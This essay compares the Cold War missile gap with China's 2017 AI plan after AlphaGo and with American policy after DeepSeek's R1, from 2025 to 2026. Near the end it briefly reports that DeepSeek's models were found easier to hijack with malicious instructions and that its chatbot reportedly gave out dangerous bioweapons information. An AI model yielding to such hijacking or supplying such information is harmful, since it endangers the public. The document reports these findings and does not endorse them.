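The correction looked like a trick because it came with a change in method. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new secretary of defense, told Congress that the agencies were now forecasting what the Soviets would probably do rather than what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, whose committees questioned Allen Dulles on 29 January, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

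### Why the error lasted

Khrushchev encouraged the overestimate. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. He also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

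The U-2 spy planes could have exposed the bluff, but they flew over the Soviet Union only 24 times and missed most of the places where missiles might be. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and from advisers who hoped for arms control. The pause left the inflated estimates uncorrected. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 piloted by Francis Gary Powers. One of his main targets was Plesetsk, the only place outside the test range where the Soviets ever deployed their first ICBM.

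Analysts were also unsure how to interpret the lack of evidence for Soviet missiles. In April 1960 a working group went through about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. Even so, CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) concedes that estimators did not treat the lack of evidence as evidence that there were no missiles. Some officers at the Strategic Air Command even argued that the Soviets had hidden them in barns and monasteries. British intelligence forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw material, so the American numbers depended a good deal on American assumptions.

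Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, wrote in a draft briefing in February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so poor that he would rather have given no numbers. He added that the estimators did not feel free to refuse because the threat was too important. The written numbers looked more certain than Kent thought they were.

Few critics outside the intelligence agencies could check the estimates. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president, told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the president's intelligence officials were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything, but he kept the U-2 secret, as he had after Sputnik. He had asked his aide Andrew Goodpaster to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer strengthened his doubts about the missile gap.

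John F. Kennedy also made the gap an issue, saying on television in October 1960 that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association judges that he consistently misdescribed the trend. He was wrong, as the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. But the agreed estimate at the time of the election still forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, while American plans from 1957 had called for 65 Atlas missiles by that year.

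### How satellites closed the gap

Corona, a secret satellite that dropped its film back to earth in a capsule, first worked in August 1960. That flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The dispute continued because ruling out additional missile sites required photographs of every likely place. By June 1961 the coverage was good enough for the CIA to cut its estimate. That summer, better photographs showed that many suspected sites were harmless or barely begun.

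Evidence also came from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, who told British and American officers that spring that the missile gap was a hoax. Analysts did not trust his word alone, but it weakened their assumption that the Soviets would deploy the ICBM they had been testing. That missile, the SS-6, was enormous and used super-cold fuel that crews could not leave in the tanks for long. The CIA later concluded that Moscow had decided in 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. On 21 September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. Four days later Alsop printed the main finding.

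The Air Force still dissented. In June it had forecast 1,450 Soviet ICBMs for 1966, and in September it again predicted a much faster build-up than the other agencies did.

### The weapons and the Soviet response

The Kennedy administration began expanding the missile programmes before it had settled, at least in public, whether the gap existed. On 30 January 1961 Kennedy announced that he was speeding up Polaris and the missile effort as a whole. A week later Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, told reporters at a background briefing that he had found no gap. The White House disavowed the resulting stories, and McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that it was at first "very embarrassed". On 8 February Kennedy said that it was too early to judge. On 28 March he asked Congress for money to raise the planned Polaris fleet from 19 submarines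 to 29 and to double production capacity for Minuteman, a new solid-fuel ICBM that could be kept ready in an underground silo. The final force was 41 Polaris submarines, with 16 missiles each, and 1,000 Minutemen, compared with roughly 500 Minutemen in Eisenhower's last plans.

That October the administration made its nuclear lead public. Gilpatric told business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could hit in a first strike. Time's *Our Real Strength* reports that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said it was partly a message to Moscow, which was disputing Western access to Berlin. The Soviets also had reason to worry about American war plans.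 According to The American Prospect, military and intelligence chiefs had briefed Kennedy in July on plans for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and some of them apparently expected the United States to have enough superiority for one by late 1963.

A year after the speech, American planes found Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that Washington's display of superiority helped push Khrushchev into sending them. Other historians put more weight on his wish to protect Fidel Castro's government from invasion, and the two motives are compatible. Khrushchev had plenty of medium-range missiles but few that could reach America from home, so putting some in Cuba was a cheap way to reduce a weakness that Gilpatric had made public. Gilpatric says in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he thought the missiles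 were an important tactical step but not a major strategic one.

Gilpatric's speech cannot explain the first large Soviet deployment. According to the State Department, American analysts had found 18 Soviet ICBM complexes by October 1963, with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. The Soviets had begun work on all 18 before December 1961, so they must have planned most of them before Gilpatric spoke. The much larger build-up came later, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs to America's 1,054. The Soviet humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat, reportedly told John McCloy, who had advised the Gaither panel, that the Americans would never be able to do that to the Soviets again.

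### Would the build-up have come anyway?

Some of the build-up would have happened without the wrong estimate. The Navy was developing Polaris before Sputnik, and the Air Force wanted thousands of ICBMs whatever the Soviets did. The worry about vulnerable bombers did not depend on a Soviet lead either. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research institute funded by the Air Force, argued in 1959 that the important number was how many American weapons would survive a first strike, not how many missiles each side had. But he too relied on the inflated numbers. After 1958 RAND received only the Air Force's estimates, so its analysts thought they were being cautious in assuming an attack by 150 missiles, while the Army and Navy expected 50.

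The missile gap probably affected the speed and size of the build-up. McNamara settled the final number of Minutemen between 1961 and 1964, after the agencies had abandoned the gap, so the false estimate cannot have been his direct reason. By then Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness, the factories had expanded and the Air Force was asking for far more than 1,000 missiles. Any successor might have exceeded Eisenhower's plans, but a president who had not campaigned on the gap seems unlikely to have doubled them so soon.

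In a 1967 speech, McNamara explained the build-up by saying that the Soviets had very few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many, and that Washington had insured itself against that possibility. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. This explanation suited him, because he was arguing against another round of weapons at the time. But it fits the documents from 1957 to 1961, in which officials kept planning against what the Soviets might be able to build. Britain had ordered eight battleships in 1909 for much the same reason, fearing secret German shipbuilding.

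Corona satellite photographs showed U.S. officials how many launchers the Soviets had, but not how many they would have in five years, and planners were buying weapons for that later date. The United States did not cancel its Minuteman missiles when the gap disappeared, and the first ten went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Satellites did more to restrain the build-up a decade later, when the two governments agreed to freeze their numbers of ICBM launchers and relied on photographs from space to check each other's compliance.

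## Policy documents: AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

Historians can follow Eisenhower's thinking about Sputnik and the missile gap in notes of his meetings. No similar records are public for China's leaders in 2016 and 2017, so research on how Beijing responds to shocks has to rely on published plans, press briefings and what advisers told reporters. These sources are good enough to test the popular claim that AlphaGo shocked China into trying to lead the world in AI.

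AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and won all three of its games against China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The best-known version of the claim comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a former AI researcher who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Lee wrote that AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik Moment" for AI. He noted that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the games in Korea and that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat. He also conceded that the excitement did not quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik.

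The comparison predates his book. It first appeared in a New York Times report on the day of the plan's release, reprinted as AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). Two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the reporter that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a profound impression on Chinese politicians. They described it as a sort of Sputnik moment that opened the way for new funding. Quartz and other outlets repeated this. By August, a version on the website of CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, credited the two professors with helping to shape the plan, although the Times had described them only as consultants. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from one newspaper's conversations with two anonymous people, who were well placed to know but worked in a field that stood to gain if politicians were impressed.

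### What is in the plan

Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English version, *Full Translation*, within two weeks of the plan's release. The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, with related industries about ten times as large.

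Ding (2018) calculated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the first target for the core industry meant a tenfold increase in three years, based on a market-research firm's estimate of about 15 billion yuan in 2017. Ding took "core" to mean general tools such as chips and algorithms, and "related" to mean products such as smart cars and robots, but the boundary is vague.

Parts of the plan suggest a race. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. One of the plan's six main tasks concerned links between civilian and military work. Universities, companies and the arms industry were to set up regular channels of communication, and AI was to support command decisions, war-gaming and weapons. The Times reported that China wanted to put AI into guided missiles, but missiles do not appear in the translated text. The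 military task takes up a single paragraph, while farming, hospitals, courts, care for the elderly and policing get much more space.

Accounts of an AI race usually leave out the plan's passages on risk. The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". It called for the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and for broader laws and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025. It also promised to take part in the global governance of AI, deepen cooperation on international rules and study shared problems such as "robot alienation", an awkward translation that probably refers to machines escaping human control. It said foreign companies were welcome to open research centres in China.

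Some of this cooperation was also meant to help China compete. The plan encouraged Chinese firms to buy foreign AI companies and spread Chinese technical standards abroad. But it also mentioned shared dangers, which a government thinking only about a race would have had little reason to do. Chinese officials could cite those passages when they later joined international talks.

### What the dates show

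The table sets the two matches among the decisions around them.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2015 | The State Council issues its Internet Plus policy, which includes support for AI |
| **March 2016** | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** |
| May 2016 | Four government agencies issue a three-year plan for Internet Plus and AI |
| July 2016 | Senior scientists propose a national AI programme and the leadership orders a plan |
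| September 2016 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering sets up a committee of experts for "AI 2.0" |
| October 2016 | The Obama White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | Beijing adds AI 2.0 to its list of "megaprojects", large state research programmes |
| **May 2017** | **AlphaGo beats Ke Jie** |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan on the 8th and releases it on the 20th |

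Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have caused the plan. At a briefing on 21 July 2017, published by the State Council Information Office (2017), the vice-minister of science, Li Meng, said that a group of academicians (members of China's national academies) led by Xu Kuangdi had proposed a major AI programme in July 2016, and that the leadership had quickly accepted the idea and ordered a plan. This was an official account given a year later, but a notice from the time supports it. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes a meeting on 1 September 2016 at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which the science ministry had commissioned to write an AI strategy reaching to 2030. The plan's 2030 end date was therefore set almost nine months before Ke Jie played. Li added that hundreds of experts had worked on the text, which the State Council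 completed six weeks after Ke's last game.

Lee Sedol's defeat fits the dates better, because the academicians made their proposal four months afterwards. But the government was already supporting AI through its 2015 Internet Plus policy, a programme to bring the internet into traditional industries. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists "fostering AI backbone enterprises" among the policy's aims. The three-year plan of May 2016, titled *"Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action Implementation Plan* in English, was written to carry out that policy. If the plan had been a response to the Go match, four agencies would have had only two months to agree on it.

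The May 2016 plan also set a target for China's AI technology and industry to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2018, with a market on the order of 100 billion yuan. People often credit this target to the State Council's 2017 plan, which postponed the date for keeping pace to 2020. The new elements in the 2017 plan were the aim of leading the world by 2030 and the backing of the whole cabinet.

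The timing of one change supports the view that AlphaGo influenced Chinese policy. In July 2016 Beijing announced fifteen megaprojects to run until 2030, including quantum communication and neuroscience but not AI. By February 2017 it had added AI as the sixteenth. Senior leaders apparently changed their minds in those seven months, after the first match and before the second. If the first match was responsible, its influence was slow and came through scientists who used the excitement to make their case for AI.

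The American reports are the main rival explanation for this shift. Ding notes that Chinese searches for AI jumped when the Obama White House published its first report, and that other analysts saw similarities between the three reports and the Chinese plan. The reports came out at least three months after the leadership ordered the plan, so they could have influenced its contents but not the decision to write it. The planners wrote that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy, and they did not mention AlphaGo. That omission is weak evidence that AlphaGo had no influence, because a cabinet was unlikely to cite a board game as grounds for industrial policy.

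Ding concludes that the plan gathered and formalised existing work, and he lists as a myth the idea that Chinese AI planning began with it. The megaprojects followed a model from a 2006 science plan, and a 2016 plan for strategic industries ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks. Chinese experts sometimes also date the programme to before 2017. A 2020 journal article by researchers from twelve Chinese institutions, reported by Synced (2020), gives the plan's period as 2015 to 2030. Yet Ding also calls the Lee Sedol match "one turning point" in China's view of AI. The two judgments can both be right, since a shock can change how much leaders care about an existing programme.

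The plan also had a motive unrelated to Google. Two of its translators, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, argued in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) that the plan was driven by a science ministry whose influence was waning. The May 2016 plan had shared responsibility among four agencies. The 2017 plan put the office that would run the programme inside the science ministry and, as Ding points out, did not mention the other three agencies.

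### What AlphaGo can explain

The strongest case for AlphaGo's influence is that it got the attention of China's leaders. Ding cites figures showing that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose more after the Lee Sedol match than at any other time in 2016. In April 2016 military researchers, some from the Central Military Commission, held a workshop on the match's implications for command decisions. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie a year later, the authorities blocked live video coverage at the last minute. Lyndon Johnson had responded to Sputnik by opening public hearings, but Chinese officials seem to have wanted fewer people to see Ke lose. They plainly thought the match mattered, at least for national pride.

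AlphaGo did not start the Chinese military's interest in AI. Ding reports that its planners had already shifted money towards AI after 2014, when the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, an attempt to keep America's military lead through new technology. That exchange is closer to an arms race than anything that followed the Go matches. AlphaGo probably contributed a vivid example of a machine beating an expert at strategy.

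The effect on spending is harder to judge. In June 2017, a month after Ke Jie's defeat and a month before the plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for AI. China's share of global equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Kai-Fu Lee attributes the 2017 figure to investors answering the government's call. But he also wrote that China caught AI fever "overnight" in March 2016, and its share that year was only 11 percent. The Ke Jie match, a new megaproject, local funds and the plan itself all came in 2017, so annual figures cannot separate their effects. China's share also depends on investment in other countries.

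Carnegie notes that the plan directed an existing system of government venture funds towards AI, with Chinese governments at various levels setting up an average of 238 new funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Private companies had started investing even earlier, and New America's essay concludes that the government was "riding a wave" of investment by companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

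China had reasons other than AlphaGo to want a national AI policy. Its economy was slowing, its population was ageing, and its leadership had been trying for a decade to rely less on foreign technology. Carnegie attributes the plan to these economic aims and does not mention the Go matches. Without AlphaGo, China would probably still have published a national AI strategy within a year or two, if only because the three-year plan ran out in 2018. The Lee Sedol match may well have brought the strategy forward and raised it to cabinet level. The match's effect on the plan resembles Sputnik's effect on the American education act, which officials had been considering before the launch, more than Sputnik's effect on NASA.

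### Growth, control and growth again

In November 2017 the ministries announced an office of fifteen agencies, led by the science ministry, to carry out the plan. They also set up an advisory committee of 27 members, most of them academics, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its chairman, Pan Yunhe, had been a leading promoter of AI 2.0, so the scientists who had lobbied for the programme now advised on it. In December the industry ministry issued its own targets for 2018 to 2020, which Triolo and Kania translated in *Translation*. The science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a "national team" and assigned each a field it already worked in.

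At the end of 2017, China had about 18,200 AI scientists and engineers, second to the United States, which had about 29,000. But it ranked only sixth in the number of top researchers, measured by publications and citations, according to Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*.

Carnegie's history argues that Beijing promotes growth when it feels behind in technology and tightens control when it feels strong. In the first period it describes, from 2017 to early 2020, AI received much money and little regulation. Local governments competed to become AI centres, and Chinese companies did well in facial and voice recognition. From 2020 to late 2022, leaders thought China had largely caught up and tightened control over technology companies. Regulators stopped Ant Group, a payments company, from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and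 wrote rules for the algorithms that recommend news and videos.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. It was a clearer case than AlphaGo of a shock from a rival's advance, because it showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind in a technology anyone could try. Regulators first reacted out of habit, proposing in April 2023 that companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no company could have done. After Chinese scholars and companies objected, the final rules in July were much softer. Carnegie treats this as a return to favoring growth. But the economy was in serious trouble, with youth unemployment above 21 percent, and Washington had imposed export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Either might have led Beijing to relax its rules without ChatGPT.

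In those same years China also talked more with its rivals, even though it felt behind. It sent a delegation to the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and held official talks on AI with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. According to Carnegie, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, the Chinese sent mainly diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some of the controls began to return.

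By the plan's wording, China met the looser targets. It led in some applications, notably facial recognition, well before 2025. The industry-size targets are harder to assess because the total depends on which companies count as AI companies. The release of ChatGPT showed that five years of state support had not put China in the lead in language models. DeepSeek, which closed most of the gap, belonged to a hedge fund and was not on the national team of 2017.

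### The plan as a warning in Washington

Americans began to use the plan as a warning the week it appeared. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* contrasted it with the Trump administration's proposals to cut science funding, and noted that the Obama White House had put unclassified federal spending on AI at only about $1 billion a year. A blog post from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, repeated the AlphaGo story and presented the plan as a threat to American leadership. According to the South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, commentators were soon calling the plan a new Sputnik moment, this time for Washington.

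Most of this was commentary by people outside government. The Times did report alarm in the American defence establishment, but it was about Chinese investment in American AI start-ups, which the Defense Department had studied before the plan came out. Creemers and colleagues expected the plan's encouragement of foreign acquisitions to add to an existing debate about screening such deals. By 2021, after four more years of Chinese progress, a commission on AI that Congress had created was warning that China could take the lead within a decade.

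There is good evidence that the plan gave Americans who wanted more spending a useful argument, but much weaker evidence that the United States spent more as a result. Showing that would require a budget request or a law whose sponsors had changed their minds because of the plan, and the commentary of 2017 and 2018 contains no example of either.

American readers also tended to treat the targets as forecasts. The 2030 target was easy to quote, but it was a poor guide to what China would have by then. Joseph Alsop had made a similar mistake with the forecasts of Soviet missiles. By February 2018, New America's essay was criticizing "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States. It noted that earlier Chinese drives, for the "internet of things" in 2008 and for "big data" in 2013, had faded.

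## Policy documents: Washington's response to DeepSeek

The effects of DeepSeek's R1 model on American policy are easier to trace than those of China's 2017 plan. The company released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American politicians were citing it by name within about a week. Over the next two years Washington tightened its chip controls and then loosened them, published a national AI plan, and accused DeepSeek of copying American models. Most of these measures were set out in dated documents, so readers can check whether the text names DeepSeek and whether officials were working on the measure before R1's release. The officials' motives are harder to establish because the Trump administration has not released records of its internal meetings.

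### What DeepSeek released

V3, released in December 2024, was a general chatbot model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek then built R1 by training V3 to reason at length before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe having the model attempt each problem sixteen times and rewarding correct answers, without showing it solutions written by people. This raised an early version's score on a mathematics contest for American high-school students from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

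The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same contest, against 79.2 for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had fully released only that December. R1 did somewhat worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent against 75.7) and much worse on short questions of fact (30.1 against 47.0). OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, so DeepSeek had matched a current American product but not the best American work. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let anyone download its model, and it published the training method.

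The $5.576 million cost of training V3 alarmed investors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure from 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that it covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and trial experiments. The company used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the rent was notional and the figure also excludes the cost of buying the chips.

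R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate, but DeepSeek did not publish that number until September 2025. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) gave the V3 figure as the cost of R1, as many reporters did that week. The two together come to about $5.9 million, so the error made little difference. The bigger mistake was comparing the cost of one training run with everything American companies were spending on research, staff and data centres.

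DeepSeek's efficiency was real, and consistent with what engineers already knew about the computing power needed for training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and estimates that training took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure.

DeepSeek's chips gave Washington more reason to worry than its costs did. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports of the company's best chips in October 2022. Washington banned exports of the H800 to China a year later. DeepSeek's researchers also used the A100, which Washington had barred in 2022, for preparatory experiments. A Chinese company could have bought both chips legally before the bans. Some people suspected that DeepSeek also had many newer chips, which it denied.

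### The first reactions

American technology shares fell sharply on Monday 27 January, and Nvidia alone lost almost $600 billion in value. That day Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries". According to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), he also saw a cheaper way of building AI as "a positive" and hoped American companies could find the same solution instead of spending billions.

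Chuck Schumer told the Senate the next day that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts* gives his full speech, in which he asked for legislation and investment and said he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the country had to "step up our game". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety, which Sacks thought had hampered American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. But Meyer noted that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

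Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) shows other politicians drawing different lessons. Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted to keep America's best models out of Chinese hands. John Cornyn, a Republican, wondered whether China was lying, but said that if the model was genuine it was good news, because American companies could build on it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Biden's AI policies. These readings mostly supported what each politician already wanted. *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda* (2025), published by the law firm Mintz on 30 January, found no suggestion that Congress would speed up new AI laws.

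### What was already under way

Much of what people later called the response to DeepSeek began before the market fell. On 13 January the Biden administration issued a rule capping exports of advanced chips to most of the world, meant to stop China from obtaining them through other countries or over the cloud, according to the FDD (2025), a hawkish think tank. The next day Biden ordered departments to offer federal land for AI data centres. Trump cancelled Biden's safety order on 20 January, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. On 21 January he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and other companies to spend $500 billion of private money on data centres.

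On 23 January Trump signed an order making it national policy to "enhance America's global AI dominance" and calling for an action plan within 180 days. The R Street Institute treats this order, along with the politicians' remarks about DeepSeek, as a sign that Washington had come to appreciate the link between technology and national strength. But Trump signed it four days before the market fell, and it does not mention DeepSeek.

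The table lists the main measures from January 2025 to the end of 2026 in four groups: device bans and bills, chips, the federal plan, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

| Date | Measure | Does it name DeepSeek? | Under way before R1? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan–Feb 2025 | Bans on government devices by the Navy, NASA, Texas, New York and others | Yes | No | Carried out |
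| Jan 2025 | Senator Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China | Covers all Chinese AI | No | Stalled |
| Feb 2025 | No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Yes | No | Stalled |
| Dec 2025 | Defence authorisation act tells the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's products | Yes | No | Became law |
| 13 Jan 2025 | Biden's worldwide chip rule | No | Yes | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | No | Under discussion | Reversed in July 2025 |
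| Jan 2026 | Rules allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | No | No | Issued |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, with an order to speed up data centres | No | Yes | Published |
| Sept 2025 | Government tests of DeepSeek's models | Yes | No | Published |
| Apr 2026 | House bill against theft of AI models | Leaves names to a later list | No | Passed in committee |
| Apr 2026 | White House memorandum on distillation | No | No | Issued |
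| Apr 2026 | State Department cable on distillation | Yes, with two others | No | Sent |
| Sept 2026 | Security agencies' advisory on distillation | Yes, with five others | No | Published |

### Devices and bills

DeepSeek clearly caused the device bans. Its app stored users' data in China, and within days of its surge in popularity the Navy, NASA and several state governments told their staff not to use it. In Congress, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed banning it from all federal devices, much as Congress did with TikTok in 2022. A narrower ban covering the Pentagon passed in the annual defence act. These measures protected government data but did little to speed up American AI.

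Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wanted to go much further, with a bill that would have prohibited trade in AI technology with China, joint research with Chinese entities and investment in certain Chinese companies. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued in its *Reporter* (2025) that the bill threatened the open-source software on which American AI also depends. Congress did not take up the bill.

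Some senators were still worried about open models. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published that August by Senator Todd Young's office (2025), they wrote that China was embedding open-source models in applications and services to compete for world leadership. They also cited reports that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military and that its chatbot had given out dangerous information about bioweapons. The letter shows that DeepSeek had become a security issue as well as a commercial one, although it was only a request for action.

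### Chips

On 30 January 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to the national security adviser. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), they asked for a review of controls on the chips DeepSeek depended on and on shipments through third countries.

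The main target was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China after Washington banned the H800. The H20 was good at running trained models, and R1 showed how much computing a reasoning model needs when people use it. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Biden's officials had already discussed such a restriction. DeepSeek probably hastened it by giving supporters of the restriction a current example, though the official reason did not mention the company.

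The restriction lasted about three months. In May the administration withdrew Biden's worldwide chip rule, which it considered a burden on American companies. In July it told Nvidia it could sell the H20 again, and Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth metals. That month Moolenaar objected that DeepSeek had exploited American technology to make cheap advances and that H20 exports would strengthen China's military, according to NewKerala's *US lawmaker warns against H20 chip sales to China*. The administration went ahead and in August agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue from the sales.

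In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent cut. The rules came out in January 2026 and drew criticism from both parties. At a House hearing that month Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said the administration was "ceding our advantage" in the race, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Oren Cass, a conservative economist, thought business executives had reshaped the policy for short-term profit. Former officials also warned that the rules would rely on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their own customers, according to Reuters' *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

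Fear of DeepSeek does not seem to have driven chip policy, since a year after R1 the government let China buy better chips than it had allowed before the release. Trade negotiations and Nvidia's argument that China should depend on American hardware had more influence. Opponents continued to object to the sales. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes testimony from Dmitri Alperovitch, the chair of a think tank, who compared them to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race".

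### The Action Plan and the federal build-out

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It recommended lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to allies. It did not mention DeepSeek. Trump had ordered the plan before the DeepSeek scare, his advisers already favoured most of its contents, and Biden had issued his own order on data centres in January, so DeepSeek served mainly to justify the plan.

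DeepSeek may also have shaped two of the plan's recommendations. One called for the United States to have leading open models of its own, which was easier to argue for after R1. The other told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions. In September the department's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. As with the Obama White House's reports and China's 2017 plan, the timing means that the shock could have influenced the plan's text but not the decision to write it.

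Washington also did not repeat the research spending that followed Sputnik. In January 2025, Meyer quoted an analyst who expected the shock to bring more federal investment in AI research and infrastructure. Four months later, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though it tried to spare AI research. Private companies paid for most of the new AI infrastructure, while the government mainly removed obstacles and provided land.

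The military measures also began before the DeepSeek shock. In 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and protect American models from theft. It replaced a 2024 Biden directive, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Concern about Chinese distillation was newer and owed more to DeepSeek.

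### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is common, and DeepSeek openly used it to make smaller versions of R1. The dispute is over whether Chinese companies secretly distilled American models in violation of the owners' terms. American officials quickly accused DeepSeek of this. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, Lutnick said the company had stolen American technology and called its conduct "outrageous" (The Washington Times, 2025).

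Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek later wrote that they had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They denied adding such text intentionally. Their explanation allows for some indirect learning from American models but does not address the charge that DeepSeek queried them on purpose.

The accusations became more specific in February 2026, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude model (Defense One, 2026). That month OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models by "new, obfuscated methods". Both companies compete with the firms they accused and held the evidence for their own claims.

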